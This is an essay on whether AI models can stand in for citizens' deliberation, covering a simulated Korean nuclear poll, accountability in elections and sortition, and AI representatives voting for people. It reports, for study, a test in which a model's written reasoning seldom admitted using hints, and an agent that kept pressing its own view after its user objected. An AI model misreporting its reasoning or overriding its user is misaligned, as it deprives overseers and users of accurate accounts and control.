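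Adding life stories to the invented people did little to help. GPT-6-sol was off by 41 points with no description of a person, 30 points when given the person's sex, age, education and region, and 31 points when the life story was added. We can't tell from invented life stories what real interviews would add, but the result shows that a vivid description of a person is no evidence of accuracy.

### What people think after learning more

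Elections record opinions as they stand on polling day. Lupia's study of California's insurance measures suggests that cues can help some uninformed voters vote much as informed ones do, but elections don't include a stage where voters find out how studying the issues would have changed their opinions. Legislators do study the issues, but their considered opinions are those of an unusual group.

Assemblies and deliberative polls show what a group of citizens thinks after learning and discussion. Disslbacher and colleagues found that only 14 percent of Good Council volunteers who hadn't taken part could say roughly how much wealth the richest 1 percent own. Taking part raised this share by about 31 percentage points. It also brought members closer to agreement on the details of tax policy, such as exempting the first €1 million.

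The sample gives less precise estimates after a discussion than before it, because people who talk in the same group influence each other. If 150 members meet in groups of 13, and opinions within a group end up slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.05, the margin of error rises from 8 to about 10 percentage points. Volunteer bias also remains. Nobody knows whether people who ignore invitations would change their minds in the same way as those who accept, because assemblies never observe them.

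Models have some success at predicting how information changes average opinion. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments with American participants, most of which tested how a message or piece of information affected people's answers. In their 2024 working paper, the predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85. *Nature* published the study in August 2026. Such predictions could help an organizer find out which arguments matter most, but predicting the public's eventual opinion is much harder. A model can rank the effects of ten messages correctly and still be wrong by 20 percentage points about how many people agree with any of them.

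### The Shin-Kori reactors, real and simulated

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were more than a quarter built. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion session. Among members who had chosen a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0 percent in the first survey, 59.3 percent in the second and 59.2 percent in the third.

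These figures stayed steady even though about a third of the panel made up its mind. The undecided share fell from 35.8 percent at the start to 3.3 percent at the end. As a share of all members, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting rose from about 28 to 39 percent. The newly decided members split much as the others already had.

Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce this with the same six models. The organizers had published individual records from the first survey, so the researchers could build 498 agents from real respondents and match the panel's mix of sex, age and starting opinion. They told each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion about the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and debated for three rounds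 in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
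| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The models started anywhere from 29 to 89 percent, and all six ended with a majority for halting construction. A government relying on any of them would have got the opposite of the panel's recommendation. The models were better at telling groups apart than they had been in the national surveys. Where real groups differed by more than five points, the models got the direction right in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, but their figures for each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

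To check for prior knowledge of the result, the researchers also asked the models directly what the panel had recommended. All six correctly answered that it had recommended resuming. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away.

In separate debates on the national survey questions, the agents gave reasons, answered each other and stayed respectful, and 35 to 50 percent of them changed sides over three rounds. To test whether the discussion had caused this, the researchers ran the same agents again but let each one see only its own earlier remarks. In five of six models, the groups reached nearly the same positions as they had with discussion, so much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on what other agents said.

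For the Shin-Kori agents, too, debating and thinking alone gave final results within nine points of each other. The researchers then showed agents a single argument against their position and varied the label saying who had made it. Without a label, the argument led 74.5 percent of GPT-6-sol's agents to switch sides. The share was 18 percent when the label attributed the argument to another participant, and 93 percent when it attributed the argument to the agent itself at an earlier point. Real participants influence each other mainly by talking, so a simulation whose agents discount what others say leaves out the main thing it is meant to reproduce.

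These results come from one poll, and the simulation was much simpler than the real event. The agents had only five facts about each person and read summaries of about 340 Korean characters a side, while the real panel spent three days with experts, question sessions and moderators. The organizers didn't release individual records from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only totals, not changes in individuals. They tested deliberation only on Korean topics, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off, and several of the models were small. They also didn't train any model on real Korean answers, as Gudiño-Rosero did with Brazilian ones. Stronger models with interviews and training data might do much better, but that remains to be shown.

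### Testing whether prediction can replace observation

Researchers can check a prediction of people's considered opinions against the results of a real deliberation. But they may have nothing to check a predicted idealized view against, because such a view may assume conditions that will never exist, such as knowing every relevant fact.

Researchers could settle the question for considered opinions with a larger version of the Shin-Kori comparison. They would recruit a random sample, collect detailed data about each person, including a long interview, and publish a prediction of what each person would think after deliberating. They would then hold a real deliberation and compare people's views afterward with the predictions.

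The prediction has to beat an easy alternative, which is to assume that opinions won't change. One way to score it is

*G* = 1 − (model's error / error from assuming no change)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that is only as accurate as assuming no change scores 0. In the Shin-Kori poll, assuming no change would have missed the final figure by 2.2 points. The closest simulation, from GPT-4.1-mini, missed by 10.1 points and scored about −3.6. In another version, the researchers told each agent which side its real respondent had started on, if any. The best result was still less accurate than repeating the first survey, missing by 5.4 points and scoring about −1.5.

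Shin-Kori is a hard case for this score because the balance between the two sides hardly moved. On the minimum wage in Dallas, where support fell by 15 points, a model that predicted 45 percent would have missed by 6 points and scored 0.6. A fair test would therefore need many topics, including some where opinions change a lot and some where they don't. It would also need scores for individuals, since a model could get the total right but be wrong about which undecided members would choose each side.

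Human groups don't always agree with each other. The researchers could split their sample into two panels that deliberate separately on the same question. If the panels ended five points apart, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to come closer than that to either one. If the model came about as close to one panel as the other panel did, and was as accurate for poor and uneducated people as for everybody else, it could reasonably replace a panel on similar questions. It would be safest to still run a real deliberation now and then to check the model's accuracy.

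Passing this test would show that a model can predict the effect of a weekend of deliberation, or perhaps of six weekends. It would be much weaker evidence that the model can predict the effect of a century of reflection, which is closer to what coherent extrapolated volition requires. Researchers could run longer deliberations and see how quickly the errors grow, but even a ten-year study would leave most of that century untested.

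Comparing models would still reveal some mistakes. If several models of the same person predict different idealized views under the same conditions, at most one is right, and Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where predictions are uncertain would apply. But agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they are trained on much of the same text and may share the same errors. For example, all six models in the Shin-Kori simulation predicted that the panel would want to stop building the reactors.

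## Who answers for a decision

If the South Korean government had relied on one of the Shin-Kori simulations instead of a real panel, it might have abandoned two partly built reactors by mistake. It would then have been unclear who was responsible.

*Lottocracy as Democracy* (Jakobi, 2024) starts from James Fearon's definition of accountability, in which one person is accountable to another if the first has a duty to act on the other's behalf and the other can punish or reward them for how they do it. Accountability also requires an identifiable decision-maker and a duty to give reasons.

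Any one of the three can be missing. If a committee closes a hospital by secret ballot, patients don't know whom to blame. If a minister closes it and refuses to explain, voters can remove the minister but can't tell whether the closure was necessary. If the minister explains everything and then retires, voters can no longer remove them. The table gives rough scores for typical arrangements, though good rules could raise some of them.

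| Method | Identifiable decider | Duty to give reasons | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elected parliament | Strong, but weaker in coalitions | Strong | Medium, since voters must find out and the politician must run again |
| Assembly advising an elected government | Strong, because the government decides | Medium, since the government may not have to reply | Medium, as for any elected government |
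| Assembly with the final say | Medium, especially if members vote in secret | Medium, if the rules demand reasons | Weak, except for misconduct |
| AI representatives | Weak | Weak | Weak, unless a law names somebody |

### Whether voters punish bad officials

Elections do well on the first two parts. In *Lottocracy Versus Democracy*, Rummens and Geenens (2023) point out that ministers have to justify themselves in parliament to opponents who gain from exposing their mistakes. Responsibility is less clear when several parties govern together, because each can blame the others.

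Some of the best evidence on whether officials face consequences comes from Brazil. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It published the reports and sent them to the media. In a 2008 paper, the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in 2004. The government audited 205 of them before the election and the other 168 after it. Because a lottery decided the timing, Ferraz and Finan could use the second group to see how well similarly corrupt mayors did when voters had not seen a report.

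Among mayors with two reported corruption violations, an audit before the election cut the chance of reelection by 7 percentage points, or about 17 percent. In places with a local radio station, the drop was 11 points. Voters punished corruption, but most of the corrupt mayors who would have won without an audit probably still won.

The prospect of another election also seems to affect how officials behave. In 2011, Ferraz and Finan reported that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent less money than mayors who couldn't. This supports Landa and Pevnick's worry about lawmakers chosen by lottery, who never face reelection.

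Other evidence is less encouraging. For the Metaketa I project, independent research teams planned seven field trials in six countries and agreed beforehand on how to combine the results. All but the Indian trial went ahead, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Before an election, the teams told randomly chosen voters how their politicians had performed. They also asked voters what they already believed, so they could tell good news from bad. Thad Dunning and colleagues reported in 2019 that, on average, neither kind of news had a detectable effect on support for the incumbent.

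Researchers told voters in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco whether official auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts. This had no clear effect on how they voted. But when asked about an invented mayor whose accounts auditors had rejected, people said they would be much less likely to vote for him. Voters seem to dislike corruption but care more about other things, such as jobs and health services, when they choose a real mayor.

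The results may differ because the audit reports reached whole towns, where radio stations could discuss them and rival candidates could campaign on them. Leaflets and messages reached scattered individuals, who may not have known whether their neighbors had heard the same news. This is only a plausible guess, since the trials also differed in many other ways. Voters probably punish bad laws less reliably than theft, because it is easier to see that stealing public money is wrong than to judge whether a pension law was wise.

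Courts may do more than voters to deter corruption. In 2018, Ferraz, Finan and Eric Avis found that an earlier audit reduced later corruption in a municipality by 8 percent and raised the chance of legal action by 20 percent. They estimated that most of the reduction came from mayors' fear of consequences other than losing an election. This matters for lotteries because courts can also punish people chosen by lot.

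### An assembly that nobody can vote out

Voters can't remove the members of a lawmaking assembly chosen by lottery. Rummens and Geenens think this is part of a larger problem, that the assembly would be a "black box" to the public. Its members are supposed to weigh arguments calmly, so its designers have to shield them from lobbyists and public pressure. Publishing the minutes or streaming the meetings would not help much, because few people read transcripts of parliamentary debates now. News media need recognizable people who disagree with each other, and ordinary citizens serving a short term are unlikely to fill that role.

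If lawmakers no longer needed votes, a citizen who disliked a new law could not vote against the people who made it. Campaign groups would also find it harder to press their demands and might wither. Rummens and Geenens give the examples of feminism and environmentalism, whose supporters developed their ideas and spread them through society over decades.

Defenders of lotteries can point to several other ways of keeping an assembly in check.

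- **Rotation.** A member who votes for a bad housing law may soon have to look for an apartment under it. Regular replacement also limits how long a bad group stays in power. However, good and bad members leave on the same day, so rotation doesn't reward or punish anyone.
- **Published reasons.** An assembly could have to publish its reasons for every law, along with the minority's objections. Landemore expects members to feel obliged to explain themselves anyway, and Mansbridge expects some to become spokespeople. Rummens and Geenens reply that speaking to the media would intimidate many members, that the volunteers would not be typical, and that nothing would happen to members who gave poor reasons.
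- **Conflict-of-interest rules.** Members could have to declare their finances, refuse gifts, and stay out of the industries they had regulated for several years. This would help with the trade association that offers jobs to former lawmakers. But a member who is honest and careless breaks no rule.
- **Review by other bodies.** A court could strike down a law, or citizens could demand a referendum on it. Rummens and Geenens object that a referendum comes late, takes a lot of effort, and works only if citizens are watching the assembly closely.

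Ancient Athens examined officials chosen by lot before they took office and audited them after they left. They could also face prosecution for misconduct. Jurors, who were also chosen by lot and had the final say in trials, faced no such audit. In Aristophanes' comedy *The Wasps*, a juror boasts of having this power without having to answer for it.

Rummens and Geenens argue that lotteries face a dilemma, because any link to the public exposes members to the pressure that the lottery was meant to keep out. This is a strong objection to spokespeople, but a weaker one to financial declarations or court review, which put little public pressure on members while they deliberate. The main problem the replies leave unsolved is bad decisions made in good faith, and elected politicians don't always answer for those either. Rummens and Geenens deliberately compare ideal versions of the two systems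 and accept that real elections fall far short. The evidence from Brazil and Metaketa I suggests that elections provide more accountability than lotteries, but by a smaller margin than the ideal versions imply.

### What happens to the European panel's recommendations

Rummens and Geenens criticize assemblies that make law, not those that only give advice. Jakobi explains that when an elected body commissions an assembly and then decides whether to follow its advice, the public can hold the elected body responsible. The disadvantage is that party politics and lobbying can influence the decision again.

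A recent example is the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience. On November 22, 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries finished three months of work and gave 23 recommendations to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The recommendations covered lifelong learning, transparency in political decisions, reliable information online, and solidarity between generations and social groups, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026).

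The European Commission has promised to use the recommendations but has not said that it must adopt any of them. Before the final session, it wrote in *European Citizens’ Panel to deliver recommendations for strengthening EU democracy* that they would "feed directly" into its work. The general procedure described in its *Closing Session of the European Citizens’ Panel on Tackling Hatred in Society* includes regular follow-up reports and information for citizens on the resulting policy actions. Neither page gives a deadline or commits the Commission to explaining why it rejects a recommendation. Borońska-Hryniewiecka and Kotýnek Krotký (2026), in *Consulting Citizens?*, describe the panels' potential to shape policy as "largely discretionary". The European Policy Centre (2023), a think tank, warned that EU institutions could ignore the recommendations or pick the ones that suited them.

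The Commission handled earlier panels' advice in different ways. In 2025, a panel on the EU's long-term budget also produced 23 recommendations. The Commission attached them to a staff paper but left out the citizens' suggestions for carrying them out. It said it had turned many of the recommendations into concrete proposals but gave no examples when a reporter asked, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission completes long term EU budget with Citizens’ Panel recommendations* (2025).

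A 2024 panel on energy efficiency got a much fuller answer. In February 2026, the Commission invited the panel's members back and responded to each of their 13 recommendations. Missions Publiques' *When Citizens’ Recommendations Influence European Policies* (2026) says that all 13 made it into European policies. The firm runs panels for the Commission, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Its examples include the REPowerEU energy plan and the Social Climate Fund, which the EU had agreed in 2022 and 2023, before the panel met. Those policies may match what the citizens wanted, but the citizens can't have caused them.

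EU law is stricter about petitions than about the Commission's citizens' panels. If a European Citizens' Initiative collects a million valid signatures and meets the other conditions, the Commission has six months to say what it will do and why. It could accept the same duty for its panels. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, the parliament already has to discuss the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons for rejecting any.

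Commissioners are also unlikely to face consequences for ignoring a panel. Citizens don't elect them directly. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it has never done so and is very unlikely to do so over a neglected recommendation on media literacy.

### Who answers for a wrong prediction

Suppose Rosa's city has 500,000 adults and lets their AI representatives vote on the $10 daily charge for driving into the center. The charge passes by 260,000 votes to 240,000. A survey later shows that the models recorded 20,000 opponents, mostly people who drive for work, as supporters, and recorded everyone else correctly. Without that error, the charge would have lost by 20,000 votes. Rosa is one of those opponents, and she wants to know who is responsible.

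The operator might say that Rosa is responsible. She accepted the terms of service and could have corrected the vote before it counted. The law often holds people to what their agents do for them. But the system was supposed to spare her the work of studying every proposal, and few users correct their AI representatives. If she is responsible for every mistake she didn't catch, she has to do that work after all.

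The operator is a better candidate. The city, or a company working for it, chose the model, collected the data and decided how to combine the predictions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that passenger had lost several hundred dollars, while Rosa has lost one vote in 500,000, which a court would find hard to value.

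The model's maker may be the only one able to correct the underlying fault, but it may have sold a general-purpose model without knowing that a city would use it to count votes. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, cover software. People can claim compensation under them for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a misreported opinion.

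Without a clear rule, all three can blame each other. Lavi's comparison between an AI delegate and a lawyer is weakest here, because a client can sue a lawyer or report them to a professional body that can end their career. A law could name the operator as responsible in advance, make it publish error rates for different groups, and cancel any result where the likely errors could change the margin by more than the winner's lead. In Rosa's city, the 20,000 errors changed the margin by 40,000, so the result would be cancelled.

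A model can immediately write a fluent explanation of Rosa's vote, but the explanation may not describe what produced the vote. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked whether AI models admitted using them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a now outdated model, relied on a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Even if every explanation were accurate, the city would have half a million separate explanations and nobody who had to defend the charge as a whole.

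### Why switching it off is not enough

Defenders of AI representatives can say that Rosa is free to switch hers off, but she would still pay the $10 daily charge. If she switches it off, the charge passes by 259,999 votes to 240,000. If she changes the vote to a no instead, it passes by 259,999 to 240,001. Unlike a customer who can take her money out of a bad bank, Rosa is still subject to the city's traffic rules after she leaves the voting system.

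To reverse the result, more than 10,000 of the 20,000 people the models got wrong would have to notice the error and correct their votes. If one in fifty did, the charge would still win by 19,200 votes after 400 corrections. Each person also faces Downs's problem, because checking takes time and a single correction almost never changes the result.

Switching off in protest can even help the other side. Suppose 30,000 opponents whose models voted correctly leave the system in anger over the mistakes. That removes 30,000 no votes, and the charge's lead grows from 20,000 to 50,000.

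An individual voter has almost no influence on an election, but an election puts named people in office, and they can lose their jobs if enough voters turn against them. Opposition parties also gain by finding and organizing people with complaints. A system of AI representatives needs something similar. For example, a city could elect the official who runs the system and give opposition parties access to its error rates. Voters could then remove that official, though they would still have no direct control over the predictions.

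### When punishment comes too late

Voting officials out does little good if their successors can't undo the decision. Rummens and Geenens say that a democratic decision is in principle never final, because the losing side can reopen the debate and try again, but an irreversible choice gives that side no second chance.

The threat of punishment is weaker as well. Suppose that an official would gain *G* from rushing a decision. Punishment deters the official only if

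*G* < *p* × *L*

where *p* is the chance of punishment and *L* is what the official would lose. There is a limit to *L*, since an official can lose a career, savings and freedom but not much more. The harm to everybody else has no such limit. If punishment would cost a minister the equivalent of $2 million and has a 50 percent chance of happening, the threat is worth $1 million. It is worth the same whether the mistake would cost the country $10 million or its whole future. If the damage will take 40 years to appear, *p* is close to zero.

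Voters are also poor at rewarding prevention. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

Irreversible choices therefore need checks before they take effect. In Sweden, parliament can change the constitution by passing the same text twice with a general election in between. Voters can then remove politicians who support the change before parliament's second vote, although they may be thinking mostly about taxes and hospitals.

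A system of random selection could require two separately drawn assemblies to approve each proposal. If 45 percent of the public supports a proposal, one random 150-member assembly has about an 11 percent chance of approving it, but the chance that two both approve it is about 1 percent. Proposals with majority support would also fail more often. With 55 percent support, the chance of approval falls from about 89 percent with one assembly to about 79 percent with two. A second assembly would do little to reduce volunteer bias, because the same kinds of people are likely to turn down both invitations.

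The equivalent with AI would be to require several separately built systems to agree. This is a weaker check than two assemblies, since models can share the same errors, as they did on Shin-Kori. The process could also require approval from a named person, like the Last Judge in Yudkowsky's proposal. That person would need enough time and knowledge to evaluate the prediction, and the power to reject it. A better check on an irreversible choice would be to have a random sample of the people the models represent deliberate in person, and to postpone the decision if their conclusions differ from the prediction.

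## How a person can challenge the result

Rosa could object to the result of her city's vote by saying that the $10 charge is a bad policy. She could also say that she never supported it and that her AI representative should not have recorded a yes.

She can challenge the policy decision by arguing about traffic and fairness. Other people can join her, and she succeeds if the city changes the charge. She can also challenge the vote recorded in her name, which is a claim about what she thinks. She needs no allies for that, and she is normally the best authority on her own views.

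Elections and lotteries seldom lead to disputes about what a particular person thinks. A ballot paper records the mark the voter made, and an assembly's report doesn't attribute views to individual citizens. A politician may say that voters want something, but that is a claim about voters as a group. AI extrapolation attributes a view to each citizen separately, and the citizen may not hold that view yet.

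### Opposition, courts and repeal

People who lose an election can keep arguing, and opposition parties have paid staff to help them. If an opposition party wins the next election on a promise to repeal a law, it may need only a few weeks to repeal it.

Constitutional changes usually take much longer. In 1983, 67 percent of Irish voters approved an amendment that kept abortion illegal unless the pregnancy threatened the woman's life. Opponents kept campaigning, and in 2018, 66 percent voted to let parliament legalize it. Opponents were always free to try again, but that did little to help women who needed an abortion during those 35 years.

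One person can get a law struck down in court without the majority that repeal needs. Mary McGee was an Irish mother of four whose doctors had warned that another pregnancy might kill her. Customs officers seized the contraceptives she had ordered from abroad, and in 1973 the Supreme Court struck down the import ban. She had to convince only three of the five judges. But courts can help only when a law violates somebody's rights, so no judge would cancel Rosa's charge just because it was unwise.

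### What Irish voters did with the assemblies' proposals

Members of an assembly who lose a vote can publish a minority report. When the French assembly on end-of-life care backed assisted dying in 2023, about a quarter of its members disagreed, and its report included their arguments. Opponents outside the assembly can use such arguments in their campaigns, though publishing them doesn't change the result.

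Elected politicians can also refuse an assembly's advice. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. *Constitutional Change and Referendums in Chile and Ireland* (Paredes, Coddou Mc Manus and Suiter, 2025) reports that the government has yet to act on the convention's recommendation to lower the voting age. *What happens after a citizens assembly* (2018) notes that a common complaint is that governments choose which recommendations to act on. When ministers set a proposal aside, the people it would have affected have no part in the decision.

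People can challenge the result in a vote of the whole public. Ireland requires a referendum for every change to its constitution, and six referendums have followed recommendations by its Constitutional Convention or the citizens' assemblies that came after it.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | 62% Yes |
| 2015 | Lower the minimum age for president from 35 to 21 | 73% No |
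| 2018 | Let parliament legalize abortion | 66% Yes |
| 2018 | Remove the offense of blasphemy | 65% Yes |
| 2024 | Extend the protection of the family beyond marriage | 68% No |
| 2024 | Replace a clause on women's duties in the home with one on care | 74% No |

Ireland's citizens' assembly and the public nearly agreed on abortion. *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* (Glennon, 2024) reports that 64 percent of the assembly's members had voted for abortion without restriction. But in March 2024, Irish voters rejected two proposed constitutional changes, and the proposal on care drew the largest No vote in the country's history, according to RTÉ's *Care referendum sees highest ever no vote in Irish ref history* (2024). Every party in parliament except the small conservative party Aontú had supported the changes (International IDEA, 2024), so voters also overruled most of their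 elected representatives. In 2022, Chileans similarly rejected a constitution drafted by an elected convention.

Irish voters could reject the government's care clause, but they couldn't choose the version a citizens' assembly had proposed. In 2021, the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality recommended obliging the state to take "reasonable measures to support care" at home and in the wider community. According to Glennon, the government weakened this to a duty to "strive to support" care, and only within families.

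Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, had 3,557 people interviewed as they left the polling stations for its *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024). Of those who voted No on the care amendment, 25 percent cited a lack of clarity or information, 16 percent saw no need for change, and 8 percent feared that the state would have less responsibility. Some of that 8 percent might have welcomed the assembly's stronger wording, while people who wanted no change would probably have rejected it too. The No votes stopped the amendment but gave the government little idea of what to propose instead.

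### When a no counts as ignorance

In the vote on Ireland's care amendment, only 31 percent of No voters rated their understanding of the issues at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 49 percent of Yes voters. According to an LSE blog post on Irish referendums, better-informed people are more likely to vote Yes. An official with these figures and a good AI model might have concluded that a well-informed public would have passed the amendment. That could be true, although people who like a proposal may also be more willing to read about it. In the referendum, each No vote counted however well the voter understood the issues.

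In the survey, 66 percent of the people interviewed said they had voted No on care, although 74 percent of voters had done so. The gap probably arose because No voters were more likely to refuse an interview. People who distrust a proposal may also refuse to give their data to an AI system, which would then have the least data on the people most likely to object.

Governments have previously treated a No vote as a sign that voters lacked information. Irish voters rejected two European Union treaties, Nice in 2001 and Lisbon in 2008, and approved each the following year (Department of the Environment, Heritage and Local Government, 2009). After the Lisbon vote, many No voters told pollsters they hadn't known enough about the treaty. Critics complained that the government kept asking until it got the answer it wanted. Still, the government had to obtain guarantees on matters such as military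 neutrality and tax, campaign again, and risk another No.

A city using AI extrapolation could skip that second vote. Rosa's attempt to object might go like this:

1. The model predicts that Rosa would support the charge if she knew how much time it would save her.
2. Rosa says that she opposes it.
3. Either the model is wrong or Rosa hasn't learned the facts that would change her mind. The city assumed from the start that she hadn't, so her answer doesn't surprise anyone.
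4. Rosa reads a briefing and still says no. The city replies that she read it too quickly, or that she hasn't talked to anyone who takes the bus.
5. Rosa talks to bus passengers and still says no. If the prediction assumes that she knows everything the AI knows, as in Arbital's account of CEV, she can never meet the conditions, and no answer she gives will count against it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Let *R* be the event that the model is right about Rosa and *W* the event that it is wrong. Then

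odds after her answer = odds before × P(her answer if *R*) / P(her answer if *W*)

Suppose the city is 80 percent sure of the prediction that she would come to support the charge, which is odds of 4 to 1. The prediction already took her opposition into account, so her first no doesn't change the odds. Now suppose she reads the briefing and still says no. If the chance of that was 30 percent with the model right and 95 percent with it wrong, the odds fall to 4 × 0.30/0.95, or about 1.26 to 1, and the city should be only 56 percent sure. If the prediction was about what she would say after a weekend of deliberation, and she attends one and still says no, the model was wrong.

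A person's objections carry weight as long as the city fixes the conditions and the probabilities before hearing them. If it can explain away each answer afterward, the odds that the model is right never change. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can ignore what they actually want and bully them in their own name, and a model would give such rulers a precise figure to support that claim.

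### A personal veto

The simplest remedy is to let Rosa's own answer replace the prediction whenever she gives one. She wouldn't have to prove anything, and nobody could dismiss her objection as ignorant. Yudkowsky's rule for friends is slightly stricter because Fred's answer is final only after he has heard the argument.

A veto over her predicted vote protects Rosa's vote but not her $10 a day. If she could veto the whole charge, any one of the city's 500,000 adults could block any decision. A veto over votes also brings back some of the uninformed opinions that extrapolation was supposed to improve on. That seems acceptable, because an official who can overrule Rosa's mistakes can also overrule her when she is right. The bigger problem is that most people will never look at their predicted vote, so a veto does nothing for them.

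A veto over the outcome makes more sense when a decision singles people out. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* discusses a form of Yudkowsky's proposal in which simulated delegates for billions of people negotiate over what a very powerful AI should do. It suggests giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts wishes that refer to that person. If 1 percent of people wanted to create a hell for everybody else, they could then no longer use this as a threat in the negotiation, because their victims would have a say. The rule would be hard to apply to a congestion charge, which affects nearly everyone in the city. And if Rosa's simulated delegate held this influence, Rosa herself would still have no way to object that the delegate had misjudged her.

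### Explaining until the person agrees

The city could instead show Rosa the reasoning behind the prediction and ask whether she accepts it. This works well in the easiest cases, such as when she hadn't heard about the time savings.

Explaining the result to Rosa works badly if the system continues until she gives in. It can keep explaining indefinitely, but her time and energy are limited, so her eventual yes might mean that she was persuaded, or only that she was worn down or wanted to stop. The explanations would also use up the time the system was meant to save.

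An experiment could test whether people agree with the model's prediction because it is accurate or because the AI is persuasive. Researchers could take 200 people who the model predicts would support the charge, then show half of them its argument that they would support it on reflection and the other half an equally polished argument that they would oppose it. If 70 people in one group and 65 in the other accept what they are told, their agreement mostly reflects how persuasive the AI is.

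Lars Hall and colleagues surveyed Swedish voters about political issues before the 2010 election, secretly changed some of the answers to favor the opposing side, and asked the voters to explain them. Participants noticed no more than 22 percent of the changes, and many gave reasons for opinions they had never expressed. A person who approves an AI's account of their views may likewise be missing errors in it and justifying opinions they never expressed.

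The city could allow one explanation per question, have an opponent of the charge write a reply, and record Rosa's answer whatever it is.

### Checking predictions against people who deliberated

The reasoning is no longer circular if some people meet the stated conditions. The city could invite a random sample of the people who say their model got them wrong to a weekend of deliberation on the charge. Suppose 200 come, and 140 still oppose it at the end. The model was then wrong about 70 percent of them, and the city could not justify dismissing other objections as ignorance.

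If only 20 of the 200 still opposed the charge, people would have more reason to trust the model in general, but Rosa might be one of the 20. The result would be a good reason to offer her a place at the next weekend, but not to overrule her. The people who come may also be the most determined objectors, so the organizers would need to pay people to attend and follow up with those who declined.

This remedy works only if people can meet the conditions, so it can't be used when the condition is a century of reflection. It also can't help someone who rejects the conditions. *Extrapolating an Obscurantist’s Volition* considers a person who would rather leave certain questions unanswered, such as whether God exists. Telling this person what they would think if they knew the answer doesn't address their objection to being judged by that standard. Rosa might similarly object that a weekend with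 traffic planners would make her think like a traffic planner. A fair system would let her challenge the list of conditions as well as the prediction.

The veto should come first among these remedies because it is the only one that gives Rosa the final decision. Tests on people who deliberate are the best protection for people who never use the veto.

### Habermolt

*Habermolt*, published in May 2026, describes a public website where AI agents discuss political and ethical questions on their users' behalf. Users can correct their agents, and researchers have observed what happens.

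An agent first interviews its user in a casual chat and saves what it learns in a text file, which serves as its memory of that person. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name, and it may also propose a statement that the whole group could support. Each agent then ranks all the proposed statements. The platform picks the winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time across the rankings. The user doesn't have to be present for any step after the interview.

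Discussions have no fixed end. When an agent adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents reconsider, and recalculates the winner. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the result updates immediately.

By the time of the report, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions on the site. The researchers compared opinions within each discussion using cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are, on which identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745 (766 opinions), compared with 0.649 (only 33 opinions) when the agent had interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with "Technical safety governance is".

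The gap suggests that when agents lack information about a user, they fall back on the underlying model's views. Agents that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions either. But people who sit through an interview about a topic may have more unusual views on it, and 33 opinions are too few to rule that out.

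Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The site sent a weekly email highlighting an action that might have misrepresented the user. An AI judge picked the action by comparing the agent's actions with the agent's memory, so the judge would probably miss any mistake already in the memory.

Users sent their agents only 15 criticisms in 12 exchanges, about half of them after an email asking for a review. Nine exchanges ended with a saved revision. Several users toned down claims that were too strong. One, for example, preferred to call AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. The agents' instructions may have caused the overly strong claims, since they banned hedging and presenting both sides. Other users added points the agent had left out, and one complained of not understanding the opinion at all.

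In one exchange, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent's new draft accepted the point but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up. The agent had treated the objection as just a missing fact, much as the city might do with Rosa.

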